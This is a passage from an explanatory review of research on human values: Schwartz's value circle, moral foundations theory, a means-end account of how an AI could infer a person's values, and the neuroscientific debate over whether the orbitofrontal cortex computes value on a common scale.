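| | Conformity | not upsetting people or breaking social rules |
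| | Tradition | the customs of a culture or religion |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | the welfare of people close to them |
| | Universalism | the welfare of all people, and of nature |

The ten values form a circle, so universalism, at the bottom of the table, is also next to self-direction, at the top. A single action can often serve two neighbouring values. Learning to skydive, for example, offers both novelty and pleasure. Values on opposite sides of the circle conflict, so someone who keeps looking for novelty and challenge will find it hard to keep life safe and stable.

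Schwartz compares the circle to a colour wheel, where each colour shades into the next and the number of divisions is a matter of convenience. In 2012, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues divided the circle into 19 values in *Refining the theory of basic individual values*. They split six of the original values into narrower ones and added two more, humility and face (protecting one's public image).

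### Drawing the circle

Schwartz's first questionnaire asked people to rate 57 abstract values as guiding principles in their lives. It worked less well with teenagers and people with less education, so he replaced it with one that never mentions values. Each item describes a person in one sentence, for example as someone who thinks it is important to be wealthy. Respondents say how similar that person is to them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). The latest version has three items for each of the 19 values.

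Some people give high ratings to everything. Researchers often correct for this by centring, which means subtracting a person's average rating from their score for each value. A 5 for benevolence counts as +1 for someone who averages 4, and as 0 for someone who averages 5.

Researchers then calculate how closely each pair of values goes together across people. In an invented example, benevolence and universalism have a correlation of 0.4, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Each has a correlation of −0.4 with power, so people who rate either one highly tend to rate power low. Multidimensional scaling turns these correlations into a map, with benevolence and universalism close together and power far from both. A flat map can rarely fit all 171 pairs of the nineteen values exactly, so the program looks for the map with the smallest overall error. If the theory is right, the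 values should appear around a ring in the predicted order.

Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022) tried this with 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, and in the combined data all 19 values appeared in the predicted order. They then rotated each group's map to line it up with the combined one, which is reasonable because a map made from correlations has no fixed orientation. The values' positions matched well along one axis in all 49 groups and along the other in 40. Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines clearly failed to match on the second axis. This is a good result for such varied groups, although the combined map they were compared with came from the same data.

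An earlier, stricter test gave more mixed results. In *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values*, Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle (2012) point out that multidimensional scaling is biased towards showing circles, so they tested a mathematical model in which the correlation between two values falls as the angle between them grows. They collected 318 sets of correlations, covering about 250,000 people, and sorted them into eight clusters with similar patterns. Three clusters, with nearly half the sets, fitted the theory well, but two others, with a quarter of the sets, clearly did not. In those two, openness merged with self-enhancement, and conservation merged with self-transcendence, so the values formed two groups instead of a circle. One of the failing clusters was mostly Eastern European, but one of the better-fitting clusters also contained many Eastern European samples, so region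 alone cannot explain the failures. Part of the reason may be that the questionnaire versions available at the time were less reliable than the one Schwartz and Cieciuch used.

The evidence that opposite values conflict is weaker than the evidence for the order of the values. Even in the three clusters that fitted well, the lowest correlations between opposite values ranged only from −0.20 to 0.04. Steinmetz and colleagues suggest that some people's tendency to agree with everything may be hiding a real opposition. Centring removes that problem but creates another, because a person's centred scores have to add up to zero, so a high score for one value forces lower scores elsewhere. This constraint can't explain why power ends up opposite universalism and not beside it, but it makes it hard to tell how much of the opposition is psychological.

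Comparing countries is also risky. In the data from Schwartz and Cieciuch, people in different groups seemed to understand nearly all the values the same way, but the same score did not reliably mean the same level of importance. The large European Social Survey uses a shorter questionnaire that can distinguish only seven of the ten values. Even for those seven, *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* warns that comparing national averages may not be meaningful. It is safer to compare the order in which each society ranks the values. *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012), which draws on findings from 82 countries, reports that the average order is similar in most societies, although individuals differ a great deal. Benevolence, self-direction and universalism usually rank near the top, and power near the bottom.

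All these correlations describe differences between people. They show that people who care unusually strongly about power tend to care less about universalism, but they do not show how the two are connected in any one person's mind.

### How well do survey values predict behaviour?

Some values predict behaviour much better than others. In *Values and Behavior*, Bardi and Schwartz (2003) found that stimulation and tradition were strongly related to the everyday behaviours that express them. Hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction were moderately related to theirs, and security, conformity, achievement and benevolence only marginally. Benevolence is in the last group even though it is usually among the values people rate highest.

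Van den Berg, Kroesen and Chorus (2022) report in *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior* that earlier studies found correlations of at most 0.2 to 0.3 between people's moral values and their moral behaviour. Squared, these correlations mean that moral values accounted for at most about 4–9% of the differences in people's behaviour. If both measures follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.3 means that about 60% of people who score above average for a value also do more than average of the matching behaviour, compared with 50% if there were no relationship. The correlations may also overstate the relationship, because most studies rely on people's reports of their own behaviour, and someone who thinks of themselves as kind may both rate kindness highly and remember being kind.

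People don't always act on their broad values. They may not notice that a value applies, or may put another value first in that situation. Van den Berg and colleagues imagine a civil servant who generally puts fairness above loyalty. She might refuse to rush through a friend's permit, but if that friend and a stranger were both drowning and she could save only one, she would save her friend rather than toss a coin. In their surveys, values worded for a specific situation predicted behaviour somewhat better than general ones.

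The strength of the correlation also varies between people. Lee, Bardi and colleagues (2022), in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, found that the link between a value and behaviour is stronger when the value is more important to someone. This would make sense if people who care slightly about tradition rarely act differently from people who don't care about it at all. Lake, Sneddon and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Into the Future Can Values Predict Behavior?*, found the same pattern among Australian adults for behaviour one and two years later, including charitable donations. So a survey is most informative about the few values that matter most to someone.

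### Moral foundations theory

Moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and other psychologists developed in the 2000s, covers only moral values, so it leaves out pleasure and excitement. According to the theory, evolution gave everyone five foundations for judging right and wrong: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Culture, upbringing and experience then develop each one to a different degree. The theory's questionnaire asks people how relevant certain considerations, such as whether someone suffered emotionally, are to their moral judgements, and how far they agree with statements such as "I am proud of my country's history".

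The scores have been most useful in the study of politics. According to *Remapping the foundations of morality*, they help to predict how people vote even after allowing for the usual demographic differences. But the paper also cites a meta-analysis in which the foundations had almost no correlation with political orientation in Black samples.

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire has more serious measurement problems than Schwartz's questionnaire. *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale* reports that people's answers fit the five proposed foundations poorly, and that response patterns differ too much between populations for meaningful comparison. It also tested a 20-item Dutch version using Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that approaches 1 when answers to questions on the same topic are strongly correlated. Every foundation scored below 0.53. Schwartz's 19 values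 averaged 0.70, although his questionnaire also measures some values less reliably. Humility, for example, reached 0.60 in only four of the 49 groups.

Critics have also asked why there should be these five foundations. Oliver Curry and colleagues assume that morality evolved to solve problems of cooperation, and derive seven moral values from this: family, group loyalty, reciprocity, bravery, respect, fairness and property rights. Van den Berg and colleagues tested a questionnaire for each theory and found that neither predicted everyday behaviour well, so behaviour offers little help in choosing between the theories.

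Schwartz's theory and moral foundations theory may partly describe the same thing. Victoria University of Wellington's *How and When Do Personal Values Guide Our Attitudes and Sociality?* summarises a meta-analysis that places care and fairness on a dimension running from concern for oneself to concern for others, much like one of the two main dimensions of Schwartz's circle. The moral foundations questionnaire lets people rate every foundation as equally important, so researchers can learn little from it about which one a person would sacrifice in a conflict. Scores on Schwartz's questionnaire, when centred on each person's average rating, at least show that person's relative priorities.

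### Values that come from other values

We could not learn from either questionnaire whether Miriam, from the first section, wants a flu vaccination. Security might be her highest value, but someone who refuses the vaccine because they think it is dangerous might also value security most. They would differ in their beliefs about the vaccine. De Font-Reaulx argues that beliefs about causes link most of a person's values, because people value many things as means to something else.

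On this account, how much a person values an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + … + Impact(o, xₙ).

Here r(o) is the value of outcome o for its own sake, and x₁ to xₙ are the further outcomes that o affects. Each Impact is the expected value of a further outcome if o happens minus its expected value if o does not happen, based on the person's own beliefs about the probabilities.

Suppose Miriam believes that the vaccine would cut her risk of flu from 20% to 8%. For her, having flu is worth −100, avoiding it is worth 0 and a sore arm is worth −2. (All these numbers are invented.) The calculation has three parts:

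- Being vaccinated has no worth for its own sake, so r = 0.
- With the vaccine, the expected cost of flu is 0.08 × −100 = −8. Without it, the cost is 0.20 × −100 = −20. The difference is +12.
- The vaccine is certain to give her a sore arm, which adds −2.

The vaccination is therefore worth 0 + 12 − 2 = +10 to her, which is the difference between her future with the vaccine (−10) and without it (−20), though both are unpleasant. If Miriam were already immune, the vaccine would not reduce her risk and its value would fall to −2, although she would dislike flu just as much.

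The probabilities have to reflect what the vaccine would cause. If mainly frail people get vaccinated, vaccinated people might catch flu more often than others, but that would be no reason for Miriam to avoid the vaccine.

De Font-Reaulx uses this structure to address what he calls the value generalisation problem. A person's behaviour reveals only some of their values, and an AI system acting on their behalf needs to predict the rest. Statistics can help when there are many similar cases, as when Spotify recommends a band to someone who has never heard it. They help much less with highly personal situations, and not at all with events that have never happened. But the system can infer that Miriam values vaccination from her desire to avoid flu and her belief that the vaccine works, even if it has no record of her choosing to be vaccinated.

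It is harder to work backwards from the value Miriam places on the vaccination to how much she minds flu. She would also value the vaccination at +10 if flu were worth −200 to her and she thought the vaccine cut her risk by only 6 percentage points, so someone who knew only the +10 would also need to find out what she believes.

### Are human values irreducibly complex?

De Font-Reaulx presents his account as a reply to a common view in AI safety, that human values are too varied to reduce to simple principles. People value things with no obvious common denominator, such as fast cars, burgers, free speech, Liverpool scoring, the survival of the tiger and a proof of Fermat's last theorem. As his main counterexample, he is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, would not want a scorpion in the bedroom, because it would threaten other things the cousin surely values,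 such as health.

The example is good evidence that many values derive from others, but much weaker evidence that those underlying values are few or simple. A fan usually wants Liverpool to score for its own sake, and nobody could infer that from the fan's attitude to health. In the formula, such a value belongs in r, which can be anything. If every outcome could have its own separate worth, we could not infer any of a person's values from the others. We can predict the cousin's attitude to the scorpion partly because we assume that hardly anyone wants a scorpion in the bedroom for its own sake.

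We might also make the prediction without reasoning about means and ends, by imagining our own reaction or by remembering that almost everyone dislikes scorpions. De Font-Reaulx points out that people can predict each other's attitudes even to catastrophes that have never happened. We can't be relying on past examples in those cases, but we could still be imagining how we would feel. So the means–end account may be right about a large share of human values, while the ends remain as varied as the list suggests. If so, an AI system would have to learn the ends separately, but it could work out many of the means.

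The account also includes little on how to identify an end. De Font-Reaulx quotes David Hume's example of a man who exercises for his health, and wants health because sickness is painful, but cannot say why he hates pain. But de Font-Reaulx finds it empirically implausible that everything people value is based on pleasure and pain.

The formula also doesn't adequately handle conflicts between ends. If Miriam's religion forbade vaccination, the formula would subtract a number for the offence against tradition from the number for her health. This assumes that she would trade one for the other at some rate, but Walasek and Brown deny that many pairs of values have such a rate.

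If Miriam believed a false rumour that the vaccine does nothing, its value to her would be −2, even though it would be +10 if she knew the facts. The means–end account separates her mistake about the vaccine from her wish to avoid flu, so a helper could see what correcting the mistake would change. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether the helper should act on the −2 or the +10.

### From broad values to the worth of an option

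If broad values guide behaviour, they presumably do so by making some options more appealing than others. An experiment in *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* supports this. Participants read about situations with two possible actions, each expressing a different value. Their values were related both to how attractive they found the actions and to which one they chose. But once the researchers allowed for attractiveness, values had no further effect on the choice.

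Brosch and Sander (2013), in *Neurocognitive mechanisms underlying value-based decision-making*, looked for the same link in the brain. They use "core values" for broad values such as Schwartz's, and "economic value" for the worth of a particular option. They hypothesise that core values help to determine economic value, so someone who cares a lot about self-interest would find selfish options more rewarding.

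In the experiment closest to this idea, Brosch and colleagues gave people chances to gain money or donate some of it to charity. People with more self-centred values donated less. Their striatum, a region deep in the brain involved in reward, also responded more strongly when they received money. Activity there fell when people decided to donate, whereas two earlier studies had found that giving increased it. Brosch and Sander think differences in study design may explain the conflicting results, because in one of the earlier studies the amount the charity received was not tied to the amount the giver lost.

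Another of their experiments suggests that judging a core value and judging an option are partly separate processes. Participants rated how important values such as "correcting injustice" were to them, and how much they liked activities such as "eating an apple". Rating activities engaged brain regions that usually track the worth of options. Rating values produced more activity in other regions, including a part of the prefrontal cortex that is also active when people think about themselves.

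In 2013 Brosch and Sander knew of only two brain-imaging studies that had examined core values directly, both their own. The evidence linking values to reward came from decisions about money, and mostly compared self-interest with concern for others. Nobody had tested, for instance, whether people who value tradition find a religious festival more rewarding.

The influence could also run the other way. Brosch and Sander suggest that people whose brains respond strongly to personal gains may get into the habit of choosing selfishly, and then come to see self-interest as one of their values. Researchers can't distinguish this from Brosch and Sander's main hypothesis with a single brain scan and questionnaire. They would have to follow the same people for years to see whether their values or their responses to reward changed first.

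## Does the brain calculate the worth of things on one scale?

Brosch and Sander's hypothesis, that broad values make some options more rewarding than others, assumes that the brain works out what each option is worth. Many neuroscientists believe that it does, and that it puts the worth of very different things on a single scale, which they call a common currency. Such a scale would let someone compare a sandwich with a concert ticket much as they would compare two sandwiches. Walasek and Brown doubt that people have one for many of the things they care about. Studying people's choices alone has not settled the matter, so neuroscientists have looked for the scale in the brain.

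Most of the search has focused on the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) and the neighbouring ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), which is closer to the midline. Many researchers count part of the OFC as vmPFC.

### How to recognise a value signal

Suppose a thirsty monkey prefers juice A to juice B when it can have one drop of either. The experimenter offers more and more of B against one drop of A, and at three drops the monkey picks each option half the time. For this monkey, then, a drop of A is worth three times as much as a drop of B. To estimate this figure from hundreds of choices, researchers fit a curve such as

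P(choose B) = Φ[η × ln(q_B / (ρ × q_A))].

Here q_A and q_B are the amounts on offer, and Φ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 and equals ½ when the bracket is zero. The relative value, ρ, is 3 for our monkey. The steepness, η, is high if the monkey switches sharply from A to B, and low if its choices are erratic.

A neuron that tracks value should respond equally to one drop of A and three drops of B, although they differ in taste and volume. In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported such neurons in the OFC of monkeys and sorted them into three groups. Offer-value cells respond to the value of one juice on offer, whether or not the monkey takes it. Chosen-value cells respond to the value of the juice the monkey takes, and choice cells signal only which juice it takes. The table shows how each group would respond for our monkey, with values in drops of B.

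| Offer | Monkey takes | Offer-value cell for B | Chosen-value cell | Choice cell for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 drop of A or 2 of B | A | 2 | 3 | high |
| 1 drop of A or 6 of B | B | 6 | 6 | low |
| 2 drops of A or 3 of B | A | 3 | 6 | high |

In the last two rows, the monkey gets different juices in different amounts, but the chosen-value cell responds identically. Together, the three groups of cells represent both the inputs to a decision and its outcome, which is why Padoa-Schioppa and others suspect that the decision happens in the OFC.

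Researchers can ask people how much they would pay for something. Cross, Webb and O’Doherty (2025), in *Is the whole the sum of its parts?*, gave each participant $20 and asked for bids on snacks and small household goods. If the experimenters later selected a bid to count, they drew a random price between $0 and $20. A participant who had bid at least that much bought the item at the random price, and otherwise kept the money. This procedure rewards honest bids, because someone who values a snack at $3 might have to pay $4 for it after bidding $5, or miss the chance to buy it for $2.50 after bidding $2. The participants then lay in an fMRI scanner and chose between each item and a fixed sum of money, while the researchers looked for brain activity that rose and fell with the bids.

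Experiments like this have given fairly consistent results. In 2013 Oscar Bartra, Joseph McGuire and Joseph Kable combined 206 fMRI studies and found that activity in the vmPFC and the ventral (lower) striatum increased with subjective value. This held when people were deciding and when they received the outcome, both for money and for other rewards such as food. Some other regions, including the anterior insula, responded strongly to both very good and very bad outcomes, which looks more like a signal of importance than of worth.

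This is good evidence that a few regions respond to the value of many kinds of things. It is weaker evidence for a single scale, because the smallest unit in a typical scan contains hundreds of thousands of neurons. Within one unit, some neurons could respond to food and others to money, and the scan would show activity in the same place for both.

### The same dollar on different scales

If the brain uses one scale, it should be able to place combinations of things on it. Cross and colleagues tested this by also asking people to bid on pairs of items. People bid an average of $3.34 for single foods and $5.96 for pairs of foods, so they valued a pair at less than the combined value of its two items. By the researchers' simplest formula, a pair of items worth $4 each is worth 0.83 + 0.73 × 4 + 0.73 × 4, or about $6.67. The discount was largest for two of the same item, as we would expect if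 a second phone charger is less useful than the first.

The scans gave some support to the idea of a common currency. The researchers trained a program to predict people's bids from their brain activity while they looked at single items, then tested it on bundles, and also did the reverse. The predictions worked in both directions in five areas of the prefrontal cortex. The researchers found no area that represented the value of only single items or only bundles.

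But the scale differed between single items and bundles. Activity in the vmPFC tracked how good an option was compared with others of its kind better than it tracked the bid in dollars. A four-dollar bid is high for a single item but low for a bundle, and the brain's response seems to reflect that. Because single items and bundles appeared in random order, this rescaling must have happened within seconds. The study had only 14 participants, but each made over 900 choices across three days.

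Divisive normalisation is the best-known explanation. It divides the value of each item by the total value of everything in view, plus a constant:

z_i = v_i / (σ + v_1 + v_2 + … + v_n).

Here v_i is the value of item i, z_i is the response to it, and σ is a positive constant. Suppose σ is 4 and a snack is worth 4. Alone, the snack produces a response of 4/8 = 0.5. Next to a second snack worth 4, each produces 4/12, so the pair produces about 0.67, which is less than the sum of their separate responses, 1. The response to the pair is also less sensitive to changes in value. Raising the single snack's value to 5 increases the response by 0.056, but the same improvement to one snack in the pair adds only 0.026. Cross and colleagues found this loss of sensitivity in three regions, including the vmPFC. The formula also predicted bids better than simple addition did. However, a rival theory in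 which the response adjusts to the range of values on offer also predicts lower sensitivity for bundles, and the experiment could not distinguish between the two explanations.

A brain has good reason to work like this. A neuron's firing rate can't go below zero or above some maximum. If one fixed scale had to cover both snacks and houses, every snack would produce almost the same response.

Normalisation still leaves a common currency for choosing among the items in view, because it divides all their values by the same denominator and so preserves their order and even the ratios between them. But we can't tell from a response of 0.33 what a snack is worth unless we also know what was next to it. The zero and unit of a utility function are arbitrary too, but they stay fixed once an economist has chosen them, whereas the brain's unit seems to change from one moment to the next.

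### Neurons and the continuity axiom

A stricter test is whether neurons respond as the axioms of utility theory require. *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom* (Grabenhorst, Schultz and Ferrari-Toniolo, 2026) applies this test to the amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal lobe with close links to the OFC. Under the continuity axiom, a monkey should have an indifference point, a probability at which it values a gamble between a large and a small reward exactly as much as a medium reward for certain.

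A neuron can also have an indifference point, which is the probability at which it responds as strongly to the gamble as to the fixed alternative. If the neuron represents the monkey's own valuation, its indifference point should match the monkey's. Grabenhorst and colleagues recorded 233 neurons in two monkeys as they made choices, and 28 of these responded to both the amount and the probability of reward when the first option appeared. In 16 of the 28, the neuron's indifference points rose and fell with the monkey's.

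The researchers acknowledge that a neuron could have an indifference point just because it fires more for larger and for likelier rewards. The match with behaviour is more informative, but it was loose. The neuronal and behavioural points agreed on average, though the differences between them had a standard deviation of 0.29 on a probability scale from 0 to 1. A neuron that tracked the average payout, regardless of the monkey's tastes, would probably show some correlation too, since a better fixed reward raises the indifference point for any sensible chooser. In a separate task, however, the neural responses matched a monkey's preferences less well when the researchers swapped in options suited to the other monkey, so individual taste does seem to affect the responses.

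In that second task the monkeys saw cues for probability and amount but had no choice to make, and only 10 of 156 neurons responded to both. Amygdala neurons may combine probability and amount into a value mainly when there is a decision to make.

### Moral and social choices

Some researchers think the same scale also covers fairness, loyalty and other people's welfare. Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc (2023), in *Economic and social values in the brain*, call this the extended common currency hypothesis. On this view, the same neurons in the vmPFC represent the value of a chocolate bar and of keeping a promise, although the information reaches them from different parts of the brain. The alternative is that social decisions depend on separate neurons, possibly in the same region.

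In 2010 Amitai Shenhav and Joshua Greene scanned people who were judging whether it was acceptable to sacrifice one person to save a group. They varied the size of the group and the chance that its members would die if nobody acted. Activity in the vmPFC tracked the expected number of lives at stake, much as it tracks the expected value of a gamble for money. This fits the extended hypothesis, but fMRI can't show that the same neurons were involved. The dilemmas were also unusually easy to put on a scale, since they traded lives against lives. A choice between honesty and kindness would be a harder test because it has no obvious number attached. The results of the charitable giving experiments described in the last section conflicted even on whether donating raises or lowers activity in the striatum.

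### The case against value signals

Hayden and Niv, in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021), argue that none of this shows that the brain calculates value. They accept that it can do so when necessary, but claim that it usually doesn't and that neuroscientists have treated a hypothesis as an established fact.

They first point out that value is hard to measure separately from choice. Researchers can make people more likely to choose a snack by repeatedly drawing their attention to it, without changing the snack, and activity in the OFC changes along with the choices. This leaves it unclear whether the OFC tracks value or just preference. A defender of the value interpretation could reply that the snack has become more valuable to the person. But if value is simply whatever predicts choice, no experiment could distinguish value from preference, and calling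 a neuron a value neuron adds nothing to calling it a preference neuron.

A monkey also pays more attention to a larger reward, is more aroused by it and prepares to reach for it more vigorously, and each of these affects activity in the same regions as value. Experiments usually involve only a few options, so even if neurons simply responded to different pictures, some would happen to respond most to the picture of the best option and least to the picture of the worst, and would look like value neurons. Many neurons in the OFC do fire less as value rises, and most do not respond to value at all.

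The evidence is mixed on whether neurons in the OFC respond to a reward in the same way whatever the alternative is. In an influential 1999 experiment by Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz, they responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better, and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Normalisation could produce this, but Hayden and Niv point out that a response that depends on the alternative looks like the result of a comparison, while a common currency is supposed to be what goes into the comparison. By contrast, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad reported in 2008 that the neurons they recorded responded to a juice in the same way whichever other juice was available.

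Hayden and Niv also argue that brains could make choices without calculating value. Someone choosing among flats like Walasek and Brown's could take the cheapest without giving any flat an overall score. Honeybee scouts, for example, inspect possible sites for a new hive. The sites differ in about 20 features that matter to the swarm, but each scout checks only three or four of those features, and not very accurately. Scouts that like a site advertise it to others, and the swarm chooses the site that gains followers fastest. A researcher who recorded one scout's signals would find that they correlated with the quality of the site, although no bee had worked out the site's overall value.

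Reinforcement learning offers another way to choose well, which is to learn a policy directly. In an actor-critic system, one part, the critic, predicts how much reward to expect in the current situation. The other part, the actor, becomes more likely to repeat an action that turns out better than predicted and less likely to repeat one that turns out worse. Suppose four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor might end up with strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0, so that it always takes the third action. No policy would earn more juice, but nobody could tell from those strengths that the second action is better than the first, or that the fourth is as good as the third.

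People sometimes behave as if they had learned in this way. In a 2015 experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues, participants learned which of two options brought rewards more often, and separately which of another two brought punishments less often. When they later chose between the worse of the rewarding options and the better of the punishing ones, they tended to pick the punishing one. Hayden and Niv say that learned values cannot explain this mistake. That seems too strong, because people who had learned values but rescaled them within each pair could make the same mistake. Perhaps the experiment rules out only values on a fixed scale, which the study of bundles also gives us reason to doubt.

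### Comparing like with like

Most experiments on monkeys present each option as a single picture, which makes it hard to tell whether neurons respond to the whole option or to one of its features. In *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, Perkins and Rich (2025) separated the features by showing two monkeys each option as a pair of bars. The left bar's height indicated how sweet a drink was, and the right bar's height indicated the chance of getting it. A camera tracked where the monkeys looked.

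The colour of each bar also determined whether taller meant better or worse. When the two sweetness bars followed opposite rules, and so did the two probability bars, the monkeys more often failed to pick an option that was better in both respects. It made no difference when the two bars *within* an option followed opposite rules. This suggests that the monkeys were comparing sweetness with sweetness and probability with probability, rather than adding up each option and comparing the totals. Their eyes also moved between matching bars more often than between the two bars of one option.

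Perkins and Rich recorded 322 neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex. A neuron that represents the total value of the chosen drink should fire more as both its sweetness and its probability increase, or fire less as both increase. About 10% of the neurons did this at any given time, and almost none did it for the drink the monkey turned down. While the monkey was choosing, 20–30% of neurons responded to a single attribute at any moment.

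The researchers found signs of a comparison only when they took account of where the monkey was looking. About 200 milliseconds after a monkey looked at a sweetness bar, some neurons fired more if that bar showed a sweeter drink, and less if the other option's bar did. When the monkey looked at the other bar, the pattern reversed. The neurons seemed to subtract the sweetness of the other drink from the sweetness of the one whose bar the monkey was looking at. The effect was clear across the population, but at any one time it was detectable in no more than 10% of individual neurons.

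How much damage does this do to the idea of a common currency? The monkeys' choices fitted a model that added sweetness and probability, each suitably weighted. If s and p stand for the weighted sweetness and probability of options 1 and 2, a monkey that compares totals picks option 1 when

(s₁ + p₁) − (s₂ + p₂) > 0.

Rearranging the terms gives

(s₁ − s₂) + (p₁ − p₂) > 0,

which is the rule for a monkey that compares attributes first and then adds up the differences. Both monkeys would make exactly the same choices, so nobody could tell them apart from their choices alone. The second monkey also needs a common scale, though it needs it later. When one drink is sweeter and the other more likely, it has to weigh an advantage in sweetness against a disadvantage in probability. Perkins and Rich's results are strong evidence against the view that the OFC always adds up each option before comparing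 them. They don't show that the brain has no common scale.

The result may also depend on the task. Separate bars are easy to compare one at a time, and both options had the same two attributes. Perkins and Rich suggest that animals might need total values to choose between options with no attributes in common, and that the vmPFC is a better place to look for those values.

### Interfering with the decision

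All the evidence so far is correlational. If the OFC compares values, interfering with it should change choices. The first section mentioned one such test, *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, in which a weak current (5–15 microamps) disrupted monkeys' comparisons of juices. The monkeys saw the two offers in turn, and the current flowed during either the first or the second. It had little effect during the first offer. During the second, when the monkeys could compare the two, it lowered the steepness η but left the relative value ρ unchanged. The monkeys did not respond more slowly or leave more trials unfinished, so the current probably hadn't just distracted them.

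In earlier experiments by the same laboratory, currents of 25 microamps or more biased the monkeys' choices, apparently by changing how much the monkeys valued the offers. A current of 125 microamps also made choices more erratic, but it may have spread to nerve fibres outside the OFC. The result with the weaker current makes it much more likely that the comparison takes place in the OFC. It doesn't show what the monkeys were comparing, though, since Perkins and Rich also found a comparison between attributes there. The earlier biases are better evidence for value signals, because they suggest that changing activity in the OFC can change what an offer is worth to the monkey.

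In rodents, researchers can make particular neurons sensitive to light and then use a laser to silence a region for a few seconds. In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020) silenced the mouse equivalent of the OFC while mice chose between water and sugar water. In all seven mice, η fell and ρ varied unpredictably from session to session. Light had no such effect in three mice whose neurons were not sensitive to it. Neurons in the region fell into groups like those in monkeys, except that they represented the value of the offer on one side of the mouse instead of the value of a particular drink.

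Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, got a similar result in rats choosing between blackcurrant and lemon drinks. With the OFC silenced, the rats chose the larger drink less reliably, and their usual preferences between flavours broke down. The researchers then showed the same rats one cue at a time, with no choice to make. With the OFC silenced, the rats still responded faster to cues for larger drinks, so they apparently still knew what each cue was worth. The OFC may therefore be necessary for using that knowledge to choose, but it may not be the only place that holds it.

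Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, found that silencing the middle part of the OFC had no effect on how six rats chose between food pellets of different flavours. The average relative value was almost unchanged at 1.65, and the test could have detected a change of about a tenth. The silencing evidently worked, because it disrupted the same rats' behaviour in another task, where they had to work harder for each successive reward. The same laboratory had previously silenced the outer part of the OFC and also found no effect on choices.

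Kuwabara and colleagues object that the earlier experiment used a virus to make the neurons sensitive to light, which takes time to work, and tested economic choice before the task that served as a check. The silencing may therefore have been weaker when the rats were choosing. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't apply so easily to the 2018 study, which began testing seven or eight weeks after the injections and found no effect at any stage. Gore and colleagues' results show that the difference in results is not simply due to using rats or mice. It may come from the part of the OFC involved, the method of silencing or the training. Gardner and colleagues think that several circuits can support the same choice, so an animal may cope without one of them.

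Studies of people with brain damage provide some support for this. A patient known as EVR, who had damage in and around the vmPFC, could spend hours discussing the menu, seating plan and atmosphere of different restaurants and still be unable to pick one. He seemed able to judge each attribute but no longer able to combine them. Most patients are much less affected. Messimeris and colleagues report that people with vmPFC damage can usually make decisions readily, though their choices are somewhat more variable. In some studies they were more likely than other people to make circular choices, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A, but their underlying preferences were still consistent once researchers accounted for the extra variability. The review concludes that the vmPFC may keep preferences steady without being essential for having them.

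Damage to the vmPFC or OFC has clearer effects when the value of something changes. After eating their fill of one food, people with vmPFC damage are more likely than others to go on choosing pictures associated with it. Monkeys with OFC damage do the same, although they learn which objects bring food as well as other monkeys do. Barack (2025), in *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, describes a theory developed partly in response to findings like these. According to this theory, the OFC keeps track of the situation an animal is in, such as which of two rules currently applies, and value is only one part of that situation. The theory has its own counterexamples. In one experiment, monkeys had to follow a strategy that nothing on the screen revealed, and those with extensive OFC damage did as well as healthy ones.

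### How defenders of value signals reply

Defenders have answered some of this evidence by narrowing their claims. Barack quotes Padoa-Schioppa's argument that the values animals use in economic choices may have nothing to do with the values they use in learning. If so, damage to the OFC could leave learning intact even if the region is central to choice. This may be right, but a brain with one value for learning and another for choosing does not have a single scale for everything.

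Another reply is to build a circuit that calculates values and check whether it resembles the brain. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* describes simulated networks of 256 neurons trained to choose between goods that varied in quantity and probability. The networks learned only from the rewards that followed their choices. All 20 networks developed offer-value, chosen-value and choice cells, and some of their neurons responded less as value rose, as many do in monkeys. Silencing these neurons made the networks choose less accurately. So neurons that Hayden and Niv consider a problem for the value theory may be a normal part of a circuit that compares values.

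The networks' input connections stored how much each good was worth and roughly multiplied quantity by probability. Connections among the neurons then compared the options, with each option's neurons suppressing those of its rival. When the researchers cut these connections, the networks could no longer choose but still contained information about value.

Ten further networks were trained only on offers in which quantity and probability never varied together. They then chose well among new combinations of the two, and monkeys can do something similar. It is hard to see how an animal could do this if it had learned only which action to take for each familiar offer.

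But the model does not show that real brains work this way. The researchers calculated each reward by multiplying the amount of a good by a fixed worth for that good, so the training already put everything on one scale. They trained the networks to predict future reward as well as to choose, which makes it less surprising that value signals appeared. And the networks multiplied quantity by probability, whereas the monkeys in Perkins and Rich's experiment seemed to add sweetness and probability. The model does weaken Hayden and Niv's contrast between learning a policy and calculating values. Its learning method adjusts a policy directly, yet the trained networks calculated values on the way to a choice.

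### What would settle it

Hayden and Niv propose a test based on addition. Suppose a monkey has learned that two pictures each mean 0.1 ml of juice and a third means 0.2 ml. The experimenter then shows the first two together for the first time. If neurons in the OFC represent value on a common scale, their activity should resemble the pattern for the third picture. If they represent the identity of the pictures, it should resemble a mixture of the patterns for the first two. The response should also stay the same if the experimenter makes the monkey choose a picture more often just by showing it repeatedly. As far as Hayden and Niv knew in 2021, nobody had carried out this test.

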